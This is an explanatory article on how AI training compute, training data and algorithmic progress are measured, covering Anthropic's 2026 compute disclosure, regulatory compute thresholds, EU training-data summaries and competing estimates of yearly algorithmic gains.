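Computation outside the final training run can be useful too. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, which developers use to find better training methods. If a final run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP makes up 12% of a developer's research computation, the other 88% is more than 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

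Training totals are better for comparing models than for tracking how fast a company is progressing. A company could double its experiments and discover much better methods while its final runs stayed the same size. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should also learn how developers allocate their compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee it.

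### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people generally overestimate how much computation the company uses to train its Claude models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some took considerably less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

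"Most" leaves room for exceptions, which could be the most capable models. In a LessWrong discussion of the figure, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov noted that it was consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more computation. McCandlish's statement also covers only released models, so it doesn't show how much computation went into the three unreleased ones described in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The latest of those scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's own measure of overall capability.

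The limit of 10<sup>26</sup> applies to a single training run, as 机器之心 reports, and it includes post-training, according to a clarification cited by backslashN. It doesn't include the company's experiments. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 70 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation, which would cost roughly $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The comparison doesn't show how much went to research, since much of the spending may have gone to serving customers, but it does show that a single run is a poor guide to a company's resources.

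The figure also doesn't show what happened before the run. Nesov speculates that one of the models, Opus 4.8, may be partly distilled from the larger Mythos 5. If he is right, and Anthropic counts computation the way the EU does, Opus 4.8's total leaves out all the computation used to train Mythos 5.

Even with these limits, the disclosure is informative. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. He now thinks they may have trained on half as much hardware, using 16-bit arithmetic instead of the 8-bit arithmetic he had assumed. Because 16-bit arithmetic runs at about half the speed, this implies about a quarter of the operations, or 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Much earlier, in March 2025, Willison (2025) published a note that quotes Anthropic as denying that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model but saying that future models would be much bigger.

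The EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so a model trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP can still be far above it. McCandlish wants lawmakers elsewhere to use the lower figure too. Anthropic called 10<sup>26</sup> a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, but it has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> since June 2026. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes the company trains more efficiently. That belief is flattering to Anthropic, and he admits that he has no access to competitors' data. But the recommendation is harder to dismiss as self-serving because it would put more of Anthropic's own models under regulation.

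### Should laws use a compute threshold?

The main advantage of compute is that developers know it early. Erben and colleagues estimate that one to three weeks before the final pretraining begins, a developer can tell whether a model will cross the threshold. Capability tests can't be run until the model exists. Outsiders can also check compute through cloud providers' records. Because compute tracks cost, a threshold mostly spares small companies and universities.

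Training compute is also hard to game, because under current methods a developer that cuts it to avoid regulation will usually get a worse model.

However, this relationship keeps shifting. In one example from the same study, a small model of 1.3 billion parameters improved its score on a set of school maths problems from 45% to 68% after specialised training that took only about 2% of the original computation. Such gains can be narrow, and small models seem to lack the flexibility of large ones, according to the study. But a narrow gain might matter a great deal to a regulator worried about one dangerous skill. Developers can also improve results by using more computation when the model answers, which adds nothing to the training total.

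Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws that assumed larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI, just as pretraining might be "hitting a wall". Pretraining has kept improving since then, and 机器之心 reports a large improvement in pretraining loss, the error in predicting unseen text, for Anthropic's internal model of November 2026. Caputo's concern about the laws still holds, but for a somewhat different reason. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which let a developer reach a given capability with less computation, both in pretraining and afterwards.

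Any counting rule also gives developers a reason to move work to wherever it doesn't count. Under the EU's rules, they could publish synthetic data or invest more in an unreleased teacher model. Erben and colleagues also worry that if regulators add up the computation of merged models, developers may avoid merging, a useful technique, because it increases their total more than it improves the model. Closing each gap with another rule would make the total harder to calculate and check, which would weaken the main reasons for using compute.

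One alternative is to limit pretraining loss directly, which Kaplan (2026) discusses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a way to slow development at the frontier. This would avoid having to decide which computation to count, but pretraining loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

There is also no agreement on where to set a compute threshold. In 2025 Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup>, because the lower one would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Anthropic now recommends 10<sup>25</sup> because 10<sup>26</sup> would miss too many capable models. Erben and colleagues want regulators with limited staff to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, whereas Anthropic's McCandlish is concerned about dangerous models that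 escape regulation altogether. According to IT之家, he says relying on 10<sup>26</sup> alone has already left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside the rules.

The study also suggests a moving threshold, set for example at a tenth of the largest known training run. In July 2026 that run was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the threshold would have been about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but the threshold would rise whenever a new run exceeded the largest known one. If some of Anthropic's frontier models took considerably less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, such a threshold could miss them.

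The same problem affects proposals for international agreements that would slow AI development by monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN argues that if frontier models need less computation than expected, secret projects could train them on clusters too small to attract attention. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities require. In his example, if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Both numbers are guesses, and another threefold gain in efficiency would reduce the requirement to about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

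The EU's system depends less on getting the number exactly right, because a developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. That makes compute a reasonable first filter, provided the Commission also tests models below the threshold. Otherwise it is unlikely to learn which of them to designate.

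## Measuring training data

Developers often report the size of their training data as a single number, such as the 14.8 trillion tokens in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. This is the number to use in the 6*ND* rule, but it is a poor measure of how much the model had to learn from. A developer can reach 15 trillion tokens by training once on 15 trillion tokens of varied text or five times on 3 trillion tokens.

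### Tokenizers and duplicates

The token count depends first on the *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers usually build one by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. More merges give longer tokens and a lower count. Sixty terabytes of text is 20 trillion tokens if a token averages three bytes, 15 trillion at four bytes, and 12 trillion at five.

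A developer can raise the token count without adding text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) tested a technique that skips some merges at random, so that the same passage divides differently each time it appears in training. The same bytes then become more tokens and take more computation to process. The technique helped only when the training data was heavily repeated.

Most developers also remove duplicates, and the rule for what counts as a duplicate can matter more than the tokenizer. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) started one experiment with 178 billion tokens of web text and had 21 billion left after removing samples that shared 100 characters. Some of the 88% they removed may have been useful, since two pages can share a copyright notice and otherwise have nothing in common. A less strict rule would have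 kept more samples, and the developer could still have called the result "deduplicated".

### What a repeated token is worth

Each full pass through the training data is called an *epoch*. A second pass can still teach the model something, but less than the same amount of new text would. Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each repetition is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, and derived a formula for *effective data*, the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful:

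*D′* = *U* + *U* × *K* × (1 − *e*<sup>−*R*/*K*</sup>).

Here *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass, and *K* is a constant that sets how fast repeats lose value. The fitted *K* is 15.387756, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the last. For one trillion unique tokens and four passes, *R* is 3 and the formula gives 1 + 15.39 × (1 − *e*<sup>−3/15.39</sup>), or about 3.7 trillion.

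| Passes over 1 trillion unique tokens | Tokens processed | Equivalent in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.6 trillion |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 15.2 trillion |
| No limit | No limit | 16.4 trillion |

The fortieth pass costs as much computation as the first but adds the equivalent of only 0.08 trillion fresh tokens.

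The evidence for the first few passes was good. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times had an error only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens once. But the constant *K* is much less certain than one would expect from a value given to six decimal places. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted it to 182 training runs together with a second constant, which describes how extra parameters lose value when a model is too large for its data. When they left out the second constant, *K* fell from 15.4 to 2.9, and the fit became only slightly worse. With that value, four passes would be worth 2.9 trillion tokens.

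The formula also assumes that extra passes over the same text never make a model worse, and its developers excluded most of the runs in which they did. Chai and Xiong found this omission serious, because about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher error than a single pass.

They used a more direct method. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters on web text, making up to 16 passes over the data. They also measured how each size of model improved with fresh data, so they could look up how much fresh text would have produced the same error as a run with repeated text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, which agrees with the older result. After the second pass, a repeated token's value depended on how much training the model got for its size. At five training tokens per parameter, the repeated tokens in an eight-pass run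 were worth zero or less on average. At 300 tokens per parameter, they were still worth about 0.65 of a fresh token.

Chai and Xiong estimate that repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, at four or five passes for models with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and at about ten passes for models with 300 tokens per parameter. The 2023 constant implies about 25 passes. The comparison is rough, because the older formula attributes part of the damage to excess parameters, but it suggests that the 15 trillion in the table is too high. The estimate for four passes may also be too high. In a separate set of runs on one billion unique tokens, the repeats in four passes were worth 0.81 of a fresh token for a model with 59 million parameters and 0.59 for one with a billion, while the formula gives 0.91. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the results can't provide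 an exact value for a frontier model.

A developer who reports both the unique tokens and the number of passes still leaves out the order in which the data was repeated, which also matters. Chai and Xiong compared runs with identical counts and found that going through one portion of the data several times before moving to the next raised the error by up to 0.46 bits per byte, in measurements that could detect differences of 0.002.

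### Languages, images, sound and synthetic text

A total token count does not show how the data is divided among languages. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one web collection for a language such as Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian leaves roughly 100 million tokens. A developer who found another 100 million tokens of Basque might double the training data available in that language, but would increase a total of 15 trillion tokens by less than a thousandth of a percent.

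Tokenizers also make it harder to compare languages. If a tokenizer is built from mostly English text, it merges fewer character sequences from other languages into single tokens, so the same message takes more tokens in those languages. Counting bytes instead doesn't remove the problem, because UTF-8, the standard encoding, uses one byte for an English letter but three for a letter in Gurmukhi, the script for Punjabi in India.

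Images and sound have no natural token count. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which sets the form for the summaries that the AI Act requires, measures text in tokens, images by number, and audio and video in hours. An icon and a detailed engineering diagram each count as one image. An hour of speech might contain 9,000 words, which is about 12,000 tokens if the model is trained only on a transcript, or 90,000 tokens if the developer converts the sound itself at 25 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model's audio data as "represented in part through transcripts".

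Synthetic text creates the opposite difficulty, because a developer can make as much of it as its chips allow. If a model rewrites one encyclopaedia article in ten styles, a program that looks for shared passages may find no duplicates. The developer then has ten articles' worth of unique tokens and one article's worth of facts. The rewriting may still be useful, just as a second pass is, but a token count can't show how useful. (The computation spent on the rewriting is a separate matter.)

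### Measuring quality

Because a token's value varies so much, researchers measure the quality of data by how well a model trained on it performs. They fix the model's design, the training recipe and usually the amount of training, change only the data, and compare the results. A developer who switched to new data and a better training method at the same time couldn't tell which of them had helped. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) used this approach to build a benchmark for training sets in *DataComp-LM*.

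Muennighoff and colleagues used the same design on a smaller scale. They trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 19 language tasks. One training set kept only the quarter of the samples that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best. This improved the scores, even though the models had to go through the smaller set about twice. Removing duplicates didn't help, but the deduplicated set was so small that the models had to go through it four times. The result therefore combines the benefit of removing duplicates with the harm from repetition. A developer with plenty of text could remove duplicates without having to repeat the rest.

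The choice of test matters as much. When the same researchers replaced up to half of the text with Python code, the average score on language tasks didn't fall. A token of code was therefore worth as much on those tasks as the text it replaced, and it would presumably have been worth more on a programming test. The researchers used task scores here because a model predicts held-out text with less error when its training set resembles that text. In another of their experiments, deduplicated data gave a higher error, but the held-out text came from the original collection, which included duplicates.

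A source's quality also depends on how many times it is repeated in training. Chai and Xiong (2026) trained on one source at a time with a fixed recipe and found that sources with more predictable text lost their value faster when repeated. A source that ranks higher after one pass may therefore rank lower after several, so a quality ranking should include the number of passes it assumes.

### Why reinforcement learning data has no agreed unit

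In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies *environments*: tasks, the software in which the model attempts them, and a way to score the attempts. Much of the text the model trains on doesn't exist until the model writes it. Here are two invented developers:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 office projects | 1,000,000 arithmetic puzzles |
| Attempts per task | 64 | 4 |
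| Total attempts | 640,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 500 |
| Tokens generated | 12.8 billion | 2 billion |
| Hours of expert work | 40,000 | 100 |

B has a hundred times as many tasks and about six times as many attempts, but A has about six times as many generated tokens and 400 times as many hours of expert work.

Each unit has a different weakness. Tasks can be trivial or nearly identical, and a program can produce a million of them overnight. Attempts are useful only if some score better than others, so the model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves. The number of tokens grows if the model becomes wordier. Expert hours are closest to what the developer paid for, but they would leave out almost everything B did, and an hour spent on a badly designed task counts as much as any other.

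The Commission's template classes feedback from AI models as synthetic data and lists human-generated data for reinforcement learning under "other sources". It doesn't require a quantity for either. OpenAI says in its summary that experienced professionals helped create examples of real-world knowledge work for GPT-6 Astra, but doesn't give the number of tasks, attempts or hours.

### What developers disclose

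Any developer that has put a general-purpose model on the EU market since 2 August 2025 must publish a summary of its training data using the European Commission's template. Developers of older models have until August 2027. For text, the developer ticks one of three size bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. Two datasets in the middle band can therefore differ in size by a factor of up to 10,000. The developer may use another unit and doesn't have to describe its tokenizer. The figure refers to the data after processing and before training, so repeated passes over the same data presumably don't count.

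The top band is already saturated. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard points out that SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, is in the same band as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra is in the top band for text, images, audio and video.

The Commission designed the template mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, not to compare models, and it chose broad bands to protect trade secrets. The summaries are often vague about sources too. The template asks for the top 10% of crawled domain names, ranked by "size of the content scraped". WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025) notes that this could mean file size, tokens or something else, and each could produce a different list. OpenAI lists types of website instead of domain names. It also names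 Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which of the archive's many versions it used, so outsiders can't look up what that version contained.

Developers were slow to start publishing summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five in January 2026, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run from Trinity College Dublin, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to lack one.

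The tracker gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Apertus, an open Swiss model, gets an A and an A+. These grades come from 242 checks, which Blankvoort and colleagues weighted by how important they judged each one to be. They also treat the template's optional fields as mandatory to reward openness. A poor grade therefore doesn't show that a developer broke the law.

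### What outsiders can estimate

If a developer doesn't publish a token count, outsiders can estimate it by rearranging the compute rule to *D* = *C*/(6*N*). Suppose they estimate that a model took 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train and has 200 billion active parameters. The model would have processed about 15 trillion tokens during training. If the compute estimate could be off by a factor of three, the range is 5 to 45 trillion. If the parameter count could also be off by a factor of two, the range widens to 2.5 to 90 trillion.

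The result is the number of tokens processed, which outsiders can't divide into unique text and repeats without more information. The EU summary helps a little. If the developer ticks "more than 10 trillion" and the central estimate of 15 trillion is right, the model went through its text less than twice on average. If the upper estimate of 90 trillion is right, it could have gone through it almost nine times.

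## Measuring improvement in algorithms

A better training method lets a developer train an equally capable model with less computation, or a more capable model with the same computation. Researchers measure the improvement as a *compute-equivalent gain*, which is the training compute the old method needs to reach a given result divided by the compute the new method needs. If the old method takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and the new one takes 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>, the gain is 4.

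Forecasters often multiply this gain by the compute a developer used, and call the product *effective compute*. With a gain of 4, a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, because the old method would have needed that much to perform as well.

Researchers can estimate the gain by looking for a trend across published models, or by training their own models with and without a particular innovation.

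### Fitting a trend to published models

To find a trend, researchers need each model's training compute, its release date and a measure of its performance. They can then pick a level of performance and track how fast the compute needed to reach it falls, or they can fit an equation to all the models at once to separate the improvement that comes with more compute from what comes with a later release date.

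Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted such equations to hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, halving roughly every eight months. According to Epoch AI's summary of the study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they tried dozens of equations and found them compatible with a wide range of rates. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. Over ten years, the lower end would compound to a 58-fold gain and the upper end to an absurd gain of about 10<sup>18</sup>-fold.

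The equation also assumes that every developer has equally good methods on any given date. But the developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, or the worst, and the fit can't separate the effects of compute and methods. Parker Whitfill raised this objection, and Ho concedes that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than his estimate.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho wrote with four colleagues, deals with part of this problem. The team put models on a single capability scale using their scores on many benchmarks. To find out how much compute contributes on its own, they compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, since the models in a family share a training recipe. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. The leading models improved by 0.297 units a year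 beyond what their extra compute explained, so the yearly gain was

*e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> ≈ 6.

The estimate depends heavily on which model family sets the value of compute. The original Llama models give a gain of 5 a year, Llama 2 gives 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. In the Llama 3.1 family, extra compute raised capability less, so the calculation attributes more of the industry's progress to better methods. The team couldn't explain why this family was different. Across all three, the confidence intervals run from 1 to 50. When the team tracked the models with the best methods for their compute instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

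*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives even faster rates for 2023 to 2025. It follows only the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. The median rate across levels is 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average is about 60-fold. These figures describe how fast developers can catch up with a level someone has already reached. This may be easier than reaching it first, because they can copy methods or learn from the leading model's outputs.

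A trend fitted to so few models can also be very inaccurate. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from these two models would give a fivefold gain every month, or about 244 million-fold (5<sup>12</sup>) in a year.

### Retraining models with parts removed

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments on a small modern transformer. They changed one component at a time and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same error. The components included how the model represents word order, the steps that keep its internal numbers in a stable range, and the *optimiser*, the rule for adjusting parameters during training.

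Most of these innovations had a gain of less than 2. Multiplying their individual gains predicted a total gain of 21.7 over an LSTM, the main type of language model before the transformer, but the full set of changes had a gain of only 7.9. Two changes may partly solve the same problem, so the second adds less after the first has been adopted. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will therefore tend to overestimate the total.

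Even including generous estimates from other research for mixture-of-experts designs (2x), better data (3x) and better tokenizers (1.6x), the total gain was only about 76x. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a gain of 22,000x between 2012 and 2023, about 290 times as large.

### Gains that grow with scale

The experiments may have been too small to show the full gain. Suppose error is proportional to *C*<sup>−0.05</sup> under an old method and *C*<sup>−0.06</sup> under a new one, where *C* is training compute, and that the two methods have the same error at some reference budget. A researcher who compared them at that budget would find no gain.

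At 100 times the budget, the new method multiplies the error by 100<sup>−0.06</sup>, or 0.76. For the old method to match that, its compute has to grow by a factor *x* such that *x*<sup>−0.05</sup> is also 0.76. That makes *x* equal to 100<sup>0.06/0.05</sup>, or about 251. The gain is 251/100, or 2.5. In general, at *k* times the reference budget the gain is

*k*<sup>0.06/0.05 − 1</sup> = *k*<sup>0.2</sup>.

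| New method's budget, relative to the reference | Old method's budget for the same error | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 251 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 15,800,000 | 16 |

The gain rises from 1 in the second row to 16 in the last only because the budget grows, since the new method stays the same. At a hundredth of the reference budget, the new method is worse than the old one, so a researcher with few chips might have discarded it. The gain also depends on which method's budget is held fixed. If the old method gets a million times the reference budget, the new one needs a tenth of that to match it, which is a gain of 10 instead of 16.

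Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect by training transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. After subtracting the part of the error that no model could remove, they found an exponent of 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high error to 29-fold at a lower one. A transformer without the improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one. They concluded that those later improvements give a nearly constant gain, although even this small difference in exponents would almost double the gain over a millionfold increase in compute.

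They identified another change whose value depends on scale, which is how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on making models larger. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.4 times the parameters and only 1.9 times the data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that both should grow by about 3.2 times. Following the earlier advice makes training much less efficient only in big runs.

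Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated all of these gains to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's balance of parameters and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes with a constant gain | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

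The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, calculated with logarithms because the gains multiply. The total gain of 3,360-fold over the period is equivalent to about 2.1-fold a year. It is smaller than the 22,000-fold figure by a factor of 6.5, which remains unexplained.

The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is fairly good, since the team saw it grow within their own experiments. The total is much less certain. The largest LSTM runs took about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a further factor of 100,000. Varying the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860. The upper end would more than explain Ho and colleagues' estimate, while the lower end would leave most of it unexplained. LSTMs might also do better with more careful tuning, because few researchers have studied how to scale them.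 The gain from Chinchilla's balance also depends on the assumption that developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022.

Scale-dependence also makes the measured rate of progress depend on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Compared with an LSTM, the gain grows by about 63% a year, but compared with an ordinary transformer of the same date, the gain stays twofold. A forecaster using the LSTM as the baseline could therefore measure rapid progress for years even if nobody found a better method than the current one.

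Developers with small budgets have benefited much less from these inventions. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the team estimates a total algorithmic gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

### Does frequent measurement solve the problem?

The dispute matters most for forecasts of what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. Some forecasters expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems find better algorithms, become more capable and then find still better ones, without more chips. Whether this happens in their models depends on how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. If past improvement came mostly from training larger models, it would slow once compute stopped growing, and the forecasts would be too high. Ho now considers an explosion less likely than he did, partly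 for this reason.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees about the direction of the error but thinks it is small. He argues that AI companies probably compare new methods with their own recent ones every few months, and that training budgets don't grow much in that time.

In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and better methods in 2026. The 2025 methods would need 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to match the second model, so the gain is about 3.3-fold. The company can remove the effect of the larger budget by testing the 2026 methods at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to match that result, the gain with compute held constant is 2.5-fold. The first calculation overstates progress, but only by about a third.

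The formula from the worked example supports him. With exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, tripling the budget raises the gain by only about 25%. Even the larger difference between LSTMs and transformers would raise it by only about 50%. Using a recent baseline also solves the starting point problem. Last year's method already includes the transformer, so the company doesn't count the transformer's growing advantage again.

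However, Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the figures that would settle the question. His argument also doesn't fix the problem with the public estimates, which often compare models across a decade of growing budgets.

Innovations can also become less effective at larger scales. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ho also notes that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependence can't easily explain. He suspects better data was responsible.

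### The price of a given score

Outsiders can see what companies charge, though not their internal comparisons. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of maths, science and games. That price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

The rate varied by task and over time. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for maths problems and 7- to 10-fold for games. They fell fastest soon after a model first reached a given score, at 66% a quarter, and slowed to 32% a quarter two years later. In one extreme case, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost 30 cents a question with an OpenAI o3 model released in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, a 725-fold drop.

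Hardware and profit margins also affect prices, so the 13-fold fall does not measure algorithmic gains alone. Suppose a company cuts its price for answering a question from 12 cents to 1 cent over a year. Better chips may have cut its costs by a factor of 1.5, and a model a quarter of the size may now reach the same score. The company may also have stopped charging double its costs because a rival entered the market. Together, these changes would explain the 12-fold fall, but only the fourfold reduction in model size relates to how the company trains its models.

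Even the smaller model may not be evidence of a better method, because a developer can train a small model on far more text than Chinchilla's balance recommends until it matches a larger one. This takes more compute in training but less for each answer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say that developers of leading models exceed that balance by up to 100 times to save compute when the model is used. The price of reaching a given score would then fall, while the compute-equivalent gain, which counts only training compute, would show no progress or even a loss.

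Profit margins can distort the trend in either direction. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium when they are the first to reach a new level, which would help explain why prices fall so fast at the start. A company that sells below cost to win customers would also appear to have made a technical advance.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate these causes. It estimates that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year overall. To reduce the effect of margins, it looks at open models, which any company can host, so competition keeps their prices closer to costs. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, it attributes about a threefold gain a year to algorithms.

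*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists that threefold figure alongside Ho and colleagues' estimate, also threefold, and a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The two threefold figures support each other less than they seem to, because Ho and colleagues' figure concerns the compute needed for pretraining up to 2023 and the other concerns the cost of running finished models. A method that reduced the compute needed for training without changing the finished model would affect only Ho and colleagues' figure.

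### Do data and post-training count as algorithms?

Most trend estimates count any improvement that compute doesn't explain as "algorithmic progress". Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should treat data as a separate term, because much of this improvement comes from better training text. He admits that he offers little detailed evidence.

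For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public dataset, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They used benchmarks because prediction error isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different text. With 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, six years of improvement gave a gain of 12 from better data and 3.7 from better recipes.

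If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The recipes alone improved by only about 1.24-fold a year. But these were small models, which have little capacity to spare for useless text and so benefit more from careful filtering. A large model would also exhaust a heavily filtered dataset and have to train on the same text again. Patel and Han add that much research on model design aimed to make larger training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits. An experiment at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP does not measure that benefit.

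Other evidence suggests a smaller role for data. Gundlach and colleagues note that in the DataComp-LM experiments, at compute budgets of 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, most older web datasets differed in efficiency by at most a factor of three. The claimed gain for the best new dataset was tenfold.

Distillation makes the distinction even harder to draw. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The apparent efficiency gain of more than 30 times comes from leaving out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation also couldn't have produced the teacher. For this reason, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled, though outsiders often can't tell which ones are.

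Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from what they include:

| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | 1.6 | Algorithms only, with data and model size held fixed |
| Patel and Han, data and recipes combined | 1.9 | Pretraining of small models, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Model design and the balance of parameters and data, extrapolated to 2023 budgets |
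| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | Everything in pretraining except compute, 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | Data, algorithms and some post-training, without distilled models |
| Ho's best guess in 2026 | 10 (2 to 50) | All of training, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | Catching up with existing capabilities, including post-training, 2023–2025 |

The rate has probably changed since these estimates. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before.

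Which estimate to use depends on the question. A forecast of how cheaply a rival could build today's best model should include gains from data and distillation, since the rival would use both. One of the lower figures should be used to estimate how much a clever researcher could achieve with the same text and chips.

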